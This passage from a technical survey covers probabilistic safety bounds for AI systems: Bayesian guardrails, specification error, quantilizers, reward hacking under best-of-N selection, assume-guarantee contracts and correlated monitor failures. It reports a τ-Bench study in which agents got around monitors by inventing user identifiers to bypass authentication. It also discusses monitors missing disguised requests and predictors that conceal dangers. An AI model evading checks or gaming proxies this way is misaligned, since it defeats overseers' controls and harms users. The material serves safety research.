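The posterior-weighted average over the theories is about 0.7%, which is far too low if the drip line is the true explanation. Taking the worst theory would always be safe, but among enough theories, one always predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the worst of only the plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. Setting α = 0.05 excludes the drip line and gives a bound of 1%, while α = 0.005 keeps it and gives a bound of 50%.

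The theorem gives the α that justifies this choice. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, and the worst prediction in the set is at least the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior cannot rise on average. A positive quantity with this property reaches 20 times its starting value with probability at most 1/20. So with probability at least 95%, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

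The data need not be independent, and the environment may change over time. δ is the probability that any of the bounds fails during the whole deployment, while C is the risk permitted for each action. If a guardrail blocks every action whose bound exceeds C, the probability of harm over n actions is at most δ + nC.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the true theory is on the list. The designer also needs to know a lower bound on that theory's prior to choose α. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then α must be below 4 × 10⁻³² for δ = 0.05, and a huge number of theories that predict harm may remain under consideration. The theorem also requires exact posteriors and an exact search for the worst theory, neither of which is feasible for a realistic world model. A companion theorem for independent data avoids the choice of α by using the theory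 with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. This is cautious enough once there is sufficient data, but the theorem does not specify how much data is needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 candidate theories, all equally likely at the start. An action that produced too high a reward caused an explosion and ended the game. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions and rewards were both low. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the simple average over theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

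In this game, the theorem gives 95% confidence only when α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. This offers limited reassurance, because the overestimates came mainly from less dangerous actions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of harm. It was hard to find a value of α that kept the guarantee and also made the guardrail useful.

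*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expands the proposal into a design for a whole system, Scientist AI, which would use a Bayesian posterior over theories to make cautious predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that conceals dangers in a coordinated way. The proof assumes that such predictors are rare among all possible ones and that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. The theorem measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior given the data, not by what happens in the real world. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it complements the 2024 bound, which still requires the true theory to be among those considered.

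### Dependent steps in agent traces

Most of the sample sizes above assume independent data. But in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe that each step in an agent's trace, the record of its actions, depends on earlier ones, so standard PAC theory does not apply directly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback, and developers update the model. These changes also undermine exchangeability.

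Ignoring dependence between steps in a trace can make a bound look much tighter than it is. With 1,000 independent traces of 50 steps each, Hoeffding's inequality would give the failure rate per step to within 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence if all 50,000 steps were independent. If a misunderstanding at the start of a trace causes every step to fail, there are only 1,000 independent samples, and the margin is 4.3 points.

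Martingale methods recover the smaller margin, but only for the average failure probability in the situations the agent has met. A martingale is a running total whose next change is zero on average, whatever has happened so far. One example is the number of failures observed minus the sum of the failure probabilities at every step, each given the history up to that step. Azuma's inequality, which Lotfi and colleagues used for tokens, therefore gives the same 0.6 points without assuming independence. The result does not extend to the situations the agent will meet next.

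The zero-failure rule holds in a similarly weakened form. Imagine a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that every step fails with probability at least p, given its history. The gambler's money grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p) after each success and vanishes at the first failure. If the hypothesis is true, the money can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 times the stake is at most 5%. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes this inequality as the basis of this kind of testing. The money reaches that level after about 3/p steps without a failure, and the test then rejects the hypothesis. The operator may check after every step and stop at any time, which ordinary confidence intervals don't allow. But the test rules out only that the risk was at least p at *every* step. This is enough to conclude that the failure rate is below p if the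 trials are independent and identical, but in a trace the risk may have been tiny at most steps and large at a few where the agent happened not to fail.

Weighted conformal prediction can cover traces too, if recent cases resemble the next one closely enough. Operators can also test for drift while the system runs by betting against exchangeability. These monitors assume exchangeable scores, and *The Premise Is the Problem* examines how this becomes a weakness when the scores come from a learner that adapts during use. Bensalem and colleagues report that nobody has yet extended any of these methods to traces of varying length in systems with several layers of safeguards.

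An engineer can avoid most of these difficulties by treating a whole trace as one sample, as Zhu and colleagues do for a model that queries a database over up to five turns. This requires independently drawn tasks, a fixed limit on trace length and an environment that behaves the same way in training and deployment. Zhu and colleagues exclude live online tools because their behaviour can change. Since each trace counts as one sample, showing a harm rate below one in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 complete runs without harm.

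## Errors in the specification

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before a test can count the runs without it. The specification sets out that decision formally and in advance. If it leaves something out, no later step detects the omission, because a proof can be valid even when it proves the wrong property. Of the four terms in the simplest end-to-end bound, the probability that the specification fails is the hardest to estimate.

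### No agreed distance

A modeller can estimate the error of a world model by comparing its predictions with what happens. Estimating the error of a specification would mean comparing it with what people meant, but nobody has written that down in full, and people disagree about it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is vague, with edge cases where people dispute whether anyone was harmed.

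Even when the intention is clear, there are several ways to measure the gap between it and the specification. Suppose the safe limit for the force on a resident's arm is 20 newtons and the specification allows 25. The gap could be 5 newtons, the share of plans whose peak force lies between 20 and 25, or the number of injuries those plans would cause. The share depends on which plans the robot considers, and the number of injuries depends on which ones it carries out. If the specification has no clause about force, the gap can't be measured in newtons.

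The most workable substitute is a disagreement rate. Let D be a distribution over plans, such as the plans human carers make on ordinary days, and let β be the probability that the specification and a competent judge disagree about a plan from D. An engineer can estimate β by asking people to judge plans sampled from D. If their judgments match the specification on about 3,000 plans in a row, the zero-failure rule lets the engineer conclude with 95% confidence that β is below 0.1%. This estimate may not hold for a planner that searches for the best plan, because such a planner does not draw its plans from D.

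### A specification that is right on 99.9% of plans

Suppose a dressing robot can choose among 100,000 plans, all equally common in ordinary practice. The specification limits the force that the gripper's sensor registers, and every plan satisfies it. Of these plans, 99,900 are safe. The other 100 twist the resident's shoulder, which the sensor does not register, so β is 0.1%. These 100 are also the quickest, because they skip the slow step of guiding the elbow.

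A planner that picks the quickest permitted plan will always hurt the resident. The certified probability of violating the specification is 0, and the real probability of harm is 1. A weaker planner might draw some plans at random and carry out the quickest of those:

| Plans compared | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

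The specification and β are the same in every row. The harm comes from where the errors lie. If speed were unrelated to twisting, the chosen plan would be harmful only 0.1% of the time. If the specification's only errors were wrongful rejections, they would waste time but hurt nobody. As with errors in a world model, the search selects for errors in one direction.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how little error is enough for catastrophe when people rate a finite set of states between 0 and 1. An AI system has its own ratings, and a test before deployment guarantees that these differ from the human ratings on at most a share β of the states. The system's ratings are catastrophic if increasingly strong optimisation, whatever the method, drives the expected human rating down to its minimum. If people rate no state as perfect,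 catastrophic ratings can pass the test as soon as β allows a single error. The proof copies the human ratings but raises the worst state's rating to 1. For example, at a railway junction with two switches, the system could rate three of the four settings as people do and give the top score to the one that causes a crash. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and the test would have to rule out even one error among them.

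A specification tolerates more errors if many states satisfy it fully. If people rate k states as perfect and use at least three ratings, the specification's ratings can be catastrophic only if they are wrong on at least k + 1 states. Otherwise a perfect state would remain among the system's best options. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' rule that it should be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. The protection fails if a second objective breaks the tie between top-rated states, as speed does in the dressing example.

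When the states form a continuum, no positive β is small enough to rule out catastrophic ratings, because a narrow spike in the ratings at the worst state adds almost nothing to the disagreement rate. Cross and colleagues concede that such a spike is unnatural. Their theorems show that catastrophic ratings exist, but not how likely training is to produce them.

### Leaving out something people value

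An omission is a more natural mistake than a spike. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world where people value several attributes but resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

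"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which the system raises equally. The total first rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, with the first two attributes at about 7.1 and the others at zero. Someone who stopped watching at the maximum would conclude that the objective worked.

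In this case the floor at zero limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which there is no such limit. For any level of value u, however low, every incomplete objective eventually leads to a value of u or less, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and that, for each level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. The second condition means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

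Naming every attribute in the objective gives a bound, though it may be weak. Cross and colleagues consider objectives that increase with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Strong optimisation then leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, so the outcome is at least as good as the worst such state. In the recommender example, that state has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, so the total can't end below 10, which is less than the 16 it started with.

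Two changes restore guaranteed gains in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In one, the robot holds every attribute the objective doesn't mention constant, so a gain in a suitably chosen objective is an equal gain for people. In the other, people regularly update the objective to mention the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the robot may waste resources, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. The theorem on updates guarantees improvement within some neighbourhood of the current state but doesn't give the neighbourhood's size.

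*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information an objective must contain to be safe under a perfect optimiser. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. Most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

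The size of this bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured. For a software agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula gives only 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, if p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding score for optimising an unrelated objective is 0.01. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups.

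Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, any amount of information, however small, allows for an imperfect objective that does better than acting without information, as long as the system optimises it only gently.

### Bounds that survive limited optimisation

In the dressing example, comparing N plans makes any one plan at most N times as likely as it is under D, so the probability of harm is at most Nβ. More generally, if a planner makes no plan more than M times as likely as it is under D, the probability of choosing a misjudged plan is at most Mβ.

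The quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, enforces such a cap (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the plans in D by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, so M is 1/q. With β = 0.1% and q = 10%, the bound is 1%, wherever the errors lie. At q = 0.1%, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound applies to each choice separately, so a robot that quantilizes 100 decisions, each with a 1% bound on the probability of harm, has a union bound of 100%. Treating a whole run as one plan avoids this, but people then have to judge whole runs. Keeping the probability of harm below one in a million with q = 1% requires β to be below 10⁻⁸, and showing that it is takes about 300 million judged plans without a disagreement. Even then, the bound covers only harms that the judges can recognise.

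Low average error does not by itself mean a good result after optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a language model that writes several candidate answers and a reward model, a learned scoring rule, that guides the choice among them. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the answers that the language model ordinarily gives. Let C measure how far a better policy departs from ordinary behaviour, as the average, over that policy's answers, of its probability divided by the ordinary one. Regret is the shortfall from the better policy's true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method, there are cases where the regret is at least

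¼ε√C.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the same error of ε = 0.01 can reduce the reward by 0.01 when C = 16 and by 0.25 when C = 10,000, depending on how unusual the best answers are.

Comparing more candidates can eventually make the choice worse. For the common method of taking the highest-scoring of N answers, the regret bound has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/N and another that grows as ε√N. Huang and colleagues prove that regret does grow this way in some cases, and in a test on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. They also give a more cautious method, which limits how much a high score can raise the probability of a rare answer. With the right setting, its regret is at most a constant times ε√C, however many candidates it draws. This bound is proportional to the error ε, so a small error adds little regret if C is moderate.

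Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure specification error by a correlation instead. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G* the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how differently the new policy and the base policy distribute their time over states and actions. Then

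G* ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The subtracted term is the most that the uncorrelated part can contribute to G. With r = 0.99 and G = 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.73 when χ² = 4, but allows a true loss of up to 0.41 when χ² = 100.

A designer can optimise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's weight as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is its correlation with the true reward. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts this weight about tenfold. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model from human feedback. In all four,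 optimising the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy, while optimising with the penalty gave a higher one. Knowing r, however, requires measuring the true reward on a sample. The result also concerns average reward, which can rise while a rare and serious harm becomes more common.

### From plain language to formulas

People usually state requirements in ordinary language, and language models can translate them into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Its main figures on translation come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates a plain-language description of a planning problem into PDDL, a standard formal language for planning. An automatic check compares the output with a correct version.

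OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but got the meaning right in only 24.8%. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. About 26% of GPT-4o's valid outputs had the right meaning, so passing a syntax check made an output almost no more likely to be right. For temporal logic, which expresses requirements about order and timing, leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time. Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Even with a 10% chance of error in each requirement, a specification with ten requirements would be entirely right only 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

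These are measured frequencies, so they can go into an end-to-end bound. An operator who accepted the best model's PDDL without checking it would have to add 66 percentage points to the bound for specification errors. That figure is too high if many of the wrong translations are merely too strict. The benchmark also counts a faithful translation of a bad requirement as correct, so the figure is too low if the plain-language requirement was itself incomplete.

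GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models now exist, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for seven of their nine principal claims at the lowest grade of certainty. Even with a better score, the main difficulty would be that a new requirement comes without a correct answer, which Planetarium has for each problem and needs in order to grade meaning. An operator who relies on a benchmark score therefore has to assume that the new requirement is like those in the benchmark.

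Some tools ask the user about ambiguous phrases or break a long requirement into simpler parts. According to Dantas and colleagues, both methods reduce errors, but neither guarantees the right meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. People could then answer a concrete question, such as whether the robot should stop if the resident says "wait" when the sleeve is almost on. Each answer can remove a wrong candidate, but comparing two candidates cannot reveal an omission they share.

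### Blocking one action at a time

A rule that is correct for single actions may be the wrong specification for a whole task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark where agents use software tools to handle customers' requests under written policies. Monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a monitor blocked a direct violation, agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

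A task that stops harmlessly before it is finished also counts as a failure, so the 5% figure does not mean that the other 95% of tasks ended in harm. But even a high blocking rate leaves a large risk that an unsafe action will get through when an agent keeps trying. If each unsafe attempt independently has a 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 71%.

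Agent-C replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones. On τ-Bench, it raised the compliance of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%, so blocking forbidden actions doesn't always make an agent less useful. The 100% covers only the rules as written, including rules about sequences of actions, so a fully compliant agent could still cause harms that the rules don't mention. These results come from a single study, and the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

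### Remedies and the numbers they give

A conservative specification accepts only safe plans, though it may also reject many safe ones. If this holds for every plan, the specification adds nothing to the end-to-end bound, however hard a planner searches, because there are no wrongly accepted plans to find. Conservatism in the specification plays the same role as sound over-approximation in the world model. Rejecting safe plans makes the system less useful. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent dressing injuries but also prevent the resident from being dressed.

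The zero depends on the argument that every accepted plan is safe. Engineers can make that argument for a physical harm with a known threshold. If no force below 40 newtons can injure an arm, limiting a motor to 30 newtons rules out that injury, though not a fall. The argument is harder to make for broad harms. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This requirement may make a mistake less likely, but it gives no figure for the bound without a proof that it excludes every harm that matters.

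Numerical margins do give a figure for a narrower kind of error. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, assigns each trajectory a margin as well as a verdict. For "the gripper always stays at least 5 centimetres from the face", the margin is the smallest distance in centimetres during the run, minus 5. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum, while "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. Like the extra clearance in the earlier gripper example, a margin of 2 centimetres absorbs errors of up to 2 centimetres in the predicted distance. The requirement would also still hold if the correct threshold were 6 centimetres.

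A margin protects against a wrong number in a formula, but not against a missing clause. For example, a sleeve can tighten around the resident's neck without changing the gripper's distance, so a large margin on that distance offers no protection. Combining clauses also requires a choice of scale, because someone must decide how many newtons count as much as a centimetre before taking the smaller of "2 centimetres" and "3 newtons". Delays need a separate margin in seconds.

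Specifying safety for the whole system can remove the need to specify some of its components. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even though they can't define correct object detection for its camera. A collision is easier to define than the right label for every image, and operators can count collisions. If each of ten component specifications had a 2% chance of being wrong, the union bound would add 20 percentage points to the total error bound, whereas a single system-level specification with the same chance would add 2. A system-level specification leaves fewer places for a mistake, but the 2% is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and the proof still needs reliable information about the components.

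An operator who is unsure what people want can keep several candidate specifications and weight them by plausibility. The weighted average probability of a violation can be low even when a plan almost certainly violates one of the unlikely candidates. Limiting the violation probability for every candidate avoids this. The bound is then the highest of those probabilities plus the probability that no candidate is right, which has to be estimated by judgement. More data may not settle which candidate is right. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most sources of data on human preferences fit several reward functions equally well, even in unlimited amounts.

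## Rules for adding up the errors of several stages

Showing that a whole system meets its safety specification requires evidence about its parts. For example, a dressing robot keeps clear of a person's face only if its camera locates the face, its planner picks a suitable path and its gripper follows that path. An assume-guarantee contract states what each part guarantees and under what assumptions, so engineers can check the parts separately and combine the results.

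### Contracts between stages

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, say a component satisfies the contract if every run that meets A also meets G. A run that breaks A therefore cannot violate the contract, whatever the component does.

Suppose the camera is guaranteed to locate the face to within 2 centimetres in adequate light. The planner's path is guaranteed to stay 6 centimetres from the face if the location is that accurate, and the gripper is guaranteed to stay within 1 centimetre of any path it receives. Each guarantee supplies what the next stage assumes, so in adequate light the gripper stays at least 5 centimetres from the face. An engineer can replace the camera with any other that assumes no more and guarantees at least as much, without checking the planner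 or gripper again.

Learned components rarely behave correctly in every run, so probabilistic contracts specify how likely correct behavior must be. In Delahaye and Caillaud's version, the contract also states how the random inputs are distributed. A component reaches level β if, with probability at least β over those inputs, it behaves correctly for every value of its other inputs. Two components with levels β₁ and β₂ together reach level β₁β₂. The theorem requires each component to have its own random inputs, which neither component controls, and treats the two sets of inputs as independent. If the room's lighting affects both the camera and the planner, they share a random input and the theorem doesn't apply.

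*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that needs no such condition. It combines levels p₁ and p₂ into p₁ + p₂ − 1, which is the union bound written for successes. A level estimated from tests also has a confidence, and the tool multiplies these confidences, so two estimates at 99.9% confidence give about 99.8%. Multiplying assumes that the evidence for each level is independent, though the failures need not be. However, the tool also lets several contracts use the same simulated runs as evidence, and estimates from the same runs are not independent. Adding the two values of δ (one minus the confidence) avoids the problem and lowers the combined confidence in this example by only 0.0001 percentage points.

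If a contract's assumption often fails, its level can overstate how reliable the component is, because the contract counts as satisfied in every run where the assumption fails. For example, if the light is adequate in only half of all runs, a camera whose contract holds in 99% of runs may misplace the face in 2% of the well-lit ones.

Vin and colleagues also split evidence by conditions, which follows a different rule. Their example is a car that brakes automatically, using the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When the radar and laser are both accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. A proof covers those conditions and tests cover the rest. Each drive is covered by either the proof or the tests, so the combined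 level is a weighted average. If the proof covers 70% of drives and tests support 95% for the remainder, the total is 98.5%. All the tests were run in a simulator, so an end-to-end bound needs a further term for the difference between the simulator and the road.

### Stages that must all work

For a chain in which every stage must work, the total depends on how the failures overlap. With each stage working 99% of the time:

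| Stages | No assumption about dependence | Independent failures | Failures that always coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | at least 97% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 10 | at least 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | at least 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 150 | at least 0% | 22% | 99% |

The second column is the union bound. It is exact when no two stages fail in the same run, for instance because one fails only in glare and another only in the dark. No one can improve on it knowing only the stages' success rates. The last column is the best possible case, since a chain can't be more reliable than its least reliable stage.

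If each of ten stages works in 99% of runs, assuming independence raises the guaranteed success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so the assumption is hardly worth arguing for. With 150 such stages and no assumption about dependence, the whole system could work in anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs. Guaranteeing 90% without such an assumption would require each of the 150 stages to work in 99.93% of runs.

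Multiplying the stages' individual success probabilities gives a safe lower limit on the chance that they all work if each stage is at least as likely to work after the earlier stages have worked as it is overall. Shared causes of failure usually help meet this condition, because a run in which the camera worked probably had good light and a steady power supply. But someone has to check, since the condition tends to fail when stages fail in opposite circumstances.

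### Shared causes and backups

Shared causes help a chain because a power cut that stops ten stages at once spoils only one run, whereas ten separate faults can spoil ten. They do the opposite to backups. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous plans, and harm follows only if both miss. They miss 0.01% together if their misses are independent, and 1% if they always miss the same plans. In general, two monitors with miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses both miss with probability

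p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of only 0.1, the rate at which both miss is 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. With no assumption about dependence, the best available upper bound on this rate is the better monitor's miss rate, so a cautious assessor assumes the other monitor adds no protection.

Keeping two development teams apart doesn't make their products fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments that repeatedly found this, and attributes it to some inputs being harder than others. Suppose two monitors check for dangerous plans, 1% of which are hard to recognise. Each monitor misses 90% of the hard plans and 0.1% of the others, or about 1% overall. Even if the monitors are independent on any given plan, 81% of the hard plans get past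 both, which is about 0.81% of all dangerous plans.

Correlation between failures matters more as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing, such as a sudden jump in capability, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of them. They recommend that research often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with the same weaknesses. For example, if one safeguard fails 1% of the time, adding a second that fails 0.5% of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a joint failure rate of 0.5%. Adding an independent one that fails 10% of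 the time instead leaves 0.1%.

A common cause can also lie in the requirements. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe while other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the pumping between tanks, and the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health. Building the alarm separately didn't help because its logic depended on the same idea.

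### Three layers for language-model agents

Bensalem and colleagues apply probabilistic contracts to agents that plan with a language model. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents before 3 p.m., check whether they have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone's rest. Three layers check its work:

| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | Example |
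| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Before any sensor reading | The plan matches the request and breaks no rule | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | After sensing, before movement | The robot acts only in conditions covered by its certification | Blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | During movement | No collisions, and contact forces within limits | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

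Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before it. Bensalem and colleagues argue that certifying all of these guarantees takes at least three stages, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. Their proof counts a single component that runs the checks in order as a three-stage design with hidden boundaries, so it establishes only the order of the checks. The case for separate components rests on the further claim that they are easier to audit.

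The paper gives four formulas for the probability that all three guarantees hold. It illustrates them with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the user, operational and functional layers, a 2% chance that any given pair fails together, and a 0.4% chance that all three do:

| Formula | How to compute it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | Add the three success rates and subtract 2 | 77.0% |
| B2 | Add to B1 the chance of joint failure for each pair | 83.0% |
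| B3 | Subtract the chance of failure from 1, counting all overlaps | 82.6% |
| B4 | Multiply each layer's success rate, given that earlier layers succeeded | 85.7% |

B1 is the union bound and is valid. B2 is not a lower bound, although the paper presents it as one. It adds back all three pairs, which counts a triple failure once too often, so B2 exceeds the true value by the probability that all three layers fail together. If each layer fails 1% of the time and the failures always coincide, B1 is 97%, the three pairs add 3 percentage points, and B2 is 100%, but the true value is 99%. The paper's table shows the error, since B2 is 83.0% and the exact figure is 82.6%. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound, because a triple failure is then subtracted three times and added back twice, so it counts once. The repaired bound is 81% for the care-home robot and 99% for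 the coinciding failures.

B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should agree. They differ because their inputs conflict. B3 uses a 2% rate for both layers failing in the same run. B4 uses a 94% success rate for the operational layer on plans that the user layer has handled correctly. Combined with the overall success rates of 95% and 90%, this implies that both layers fail in 4.3% of runs.

Bensalem and colleagues offer these inputs as illustrations, loosely based on published results for similar components. Even the best total leaves about one run in seven without a full guarantee. The 90% for the operational layer assumes a purpose-built checker. Unaided language models missed 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% of disguised ones. If the operational layer also missed 71%, B1 would fall to 16%.

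The paper adds that strengthening one layer can't compensate for a weakness in another, but this is not true in general. In the paper's example, the operational layer drops to 75%, and raising both other layers to 99% brings B1 back only to 73%. If the operational layer instead drops to 85%, raising the functional layer from 92% to 97% restores B1 exactly. However, improving the other layers can't lift the system above its weakest layer.

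These formulas are hard to turn into a usable certificate. Each success rate is an estimate with its own margin of error, and the margins add up. If three estimates are each within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, and nothing is known about how their errors depend on one another, B1 is within 3 points at only 85% confidence. B4 requires rates measured after the earlier layers have succeeded, which are harder to obtain. An error of 4 points in the operational rate changes B4 by 3.6 points.

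If several layers use the same language model, a single flaw can make them fail together. Bensalem and colleagues warn that more joint failure makes the bounds look better while the true risk rises. This is right if the shared flaw also makes each layer fail more often, or if the designers count on one layer to catch another's mistakes. It is wrong if the failure rates are fixed and no layer serves as a backup, because greater overlap then leaves fewer runs in which anything fails. The paper suggests using different language models, or basing the functional layer on a separate model of the robot's motion. Using different language models is only a partial remedy, because leading models learn from much the same data and all the layers process the same plan.

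The last obstacle is drift. Replacing the language model means estimating every rate again, and a change in the surroundings can break an assumption without anyone noticing. Under an ordinary contract, a broken assumption voids the guarantee. One proposed remedy is a robust contract, in which a violation of size ε weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. That would be graceful degradation by definition, but it requires a way to measure the size of a violation. Engineers can measure distances and delays, but nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of a plan written in words. The layers also form a loop, because they send problems back up for replanning. The small-gain theorem shows that a proportional response from each part is not enough to keep a loop's errors small.

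### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Multiplying two small probabilities is legitimate in one kind of system. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument after one of them had worked on assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

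Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. Hence

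P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This step is not valid for two channels that both fail occasionally. A failure of one suggests that the demand is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too. Imperfection, by contrast, is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary with the demand.

The product is valid when both probabilities are known, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term C, the probability of a common fault that defeats both channels:

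P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If much more work reduces p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still about 10⁻⁵. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and civil nuclear plants have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

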